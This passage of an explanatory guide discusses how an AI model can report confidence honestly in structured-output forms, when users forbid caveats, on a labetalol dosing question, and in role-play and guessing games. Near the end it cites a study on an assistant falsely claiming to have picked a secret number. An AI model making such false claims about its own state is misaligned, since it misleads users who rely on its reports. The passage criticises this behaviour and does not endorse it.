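| The king founded the university in 1632 | The historical event |
| The chance is about 90%, as a rough estimate | The model gives 90% as its sincere best estimate, and nobody has supplied a measurement |
| It didn't search the web | The record of the conversation contains no web search |
| It can't observe how its network came up with the year | The product gives the model no record of that computation |
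| The university reopened in 1802 | The historical event |
| It searched past chats and found nothing | The search call and its empty result |

The second row makes the statement honest but doesn't make the figure well calibrated. After the first explanation, the assistant can shorten the report to "Estimate: 90%. No web search. Nothing relevant in past chats", as long as it has searched those chats again.

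### A program that requires a number

Developers often have a model fill in a form that another program reads. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guarantees that each reply matches the developer's format, so a required field is never missing, but it doesn't guarantee that the value in the field has any basis. dottxt, a company that makes software for structured output, warns that making every field required "forces the model to hallucinate values for missing data".

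If the developer can change the form, the field should accept an empty value called null. dottxt's *Optional vs null* explains that null means "we asked, but the answer is unknown". If the program accepts only a number, a truthful record could be:

> answer: 1632
> confidence_estimate: 90
> estimate_source: model

The first line is true because of the historical event. The second is true because 90 is the model's best estimate and the field's name describes it as an estimate. The third is true because the figure didn't come from a test record or repeated runs. The same 90 would be false in a field called "token_probability", which the developer's program should fill in with the provider's figures, if there are any.

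A program that acts on an assistant's confidence figure may misuse it even if the assistant reported it honestly. Barking Iguana's *Pop Quiz* describes a support team whose assistant ends each answer with a confidence percentage. Answers marked 95% or more go straight to customers, and the rest go to a human. The blog calls this unsound and recommends software that compares each answer with the company's help articles. Its claim that the figure tracks fluency rather than truth is exaggerated, since GPT-5.2's figures did help separate right answers from wrong ones. But about 15% of the answers GPT-5.2 marked 95 were wrong, which is far too many to send to customers unchecked.

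### A user who forbids caveats

Another user writes: "Give me the year and a percentage. No caveats, no disclaimers." The assistant can comply:

> 1632. Estimate: 90%.

The year is true because the event happened then, and the second part is true because 90% is the model's best estimate. The word "estimate" only identifies the kind of number, so it doesn't break the user's rule. If the user objects to that word too, the assistant can explain once what the number means and then leave the word out, because someone who knows the figure is a guess and wants it anyway isn't misled.

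A ban on caveats doesn't allow a false statement. If the user asks for "the exact probability your network computed, no caveats", the assistant can be just as brief:

> 1632. Network probability: not available to me.

The second part answers the question directly, and it is true if the product hasn't put that probability in the model's context. The assistant should also mention a specific problem, such as two sources that give different years, because that tells the user something about the answer, which a general disclaimer doesn't.

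### A high-stakes question

Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 people, each of whom saw one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The medical question was about the recommended dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The correct answer gave a typical starting dose of 100 mg twice a day, and the wrong one gave 500 mg.

Participants could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. Across the three topics, they rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 out of 5 and wrong answers at 3.63. Marking an answer as high confidence instead of low raised its rating by about as much as that difference, so a percentage alone could make a dangerous answer more convincing.

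In the cost example, checking everything was by far the best choice when errors were very expensive. The assistant should therefore look up the dose before answering. Suppose the Tartu user, whose standing instruction still applies, asks about labetalol, and the assistant has opened the official prescribing information:

> The prescribing information I just opened gives a starting dose of 100 mg twice a day for adults with high blood pressure. I'd estimate a 95% chance that this is the standard starting dose. I found nothing about your health in your saved notes and don't know your other conditions or medicines, so I can't tell whether that dose is safe for you. My estimate can't replace medical advice, so it's important to check with your doctor or pharmacist before you take any.

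The first sentence is true if the document is in the context and contains that dose. The second is true only if neither the conversation nor the saved notes mention the user's health. If a note mentioned asthma, which can make labetalol dangerous, the sentence would be false and harmful. The third is a sound request because a doctor or pharmacist can consider facts the assistant lacks.

The 95% in the fourth sentence must be the assistant's sincere estimate, and it is about the standard dose, not the user's safety. The warning that follows is true because even certainty about the standard dose would not show that it suits this user. The last sentence is true if the assistant has checked the saved notes. The opening sentence and the note search also address the user's request for the steps.

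If the assistant can't open a reliable source, a partial refusal is better than a number from memory:

> I couldn't open the prescribing information, so I won't give a dose from memory. Please use the leaflet or ask your pharmacist.

The first sentence is true if the attempt failed and the assistant gives no dose for that reason. The second is sound advice because both can supply the dose.

### A number wanted only as a game

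A user might write: "Be my ship's computer and give me a certainty to two decimal places after every answer. It's just for fun." The assistant can play along:

> The University of Tartu dates from 1632, Captain. Certainty: 98.73 per cent.

The first sentence is true because of the historical event, and "Captain" is part of the game. The second isn't a sincere claim, because the user knowingly asked for a fictional figure. If the user then asks "but seriously, how sure are you?", the assistant should leave the role and give its real estimate.

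A guessing game is different, because the player expects a secret number to exist. If the product has no hidden place to store one, the assistant could write:

> I can't keep a secret number in this chat without writing it where you can see it. You pick one, and I'll guess.

The first sentence is true only in such a product. The second is an offer, which the assistant fulfills by guessing. Kocakir and Ugurdag consider "I have picked a number" a false statement by the assistant about its own state, even if unintentional. They think saying at the end that it has forgotten the number is more honest than inventing one, but by then the player has spent the whole game guessing a number that never existed.
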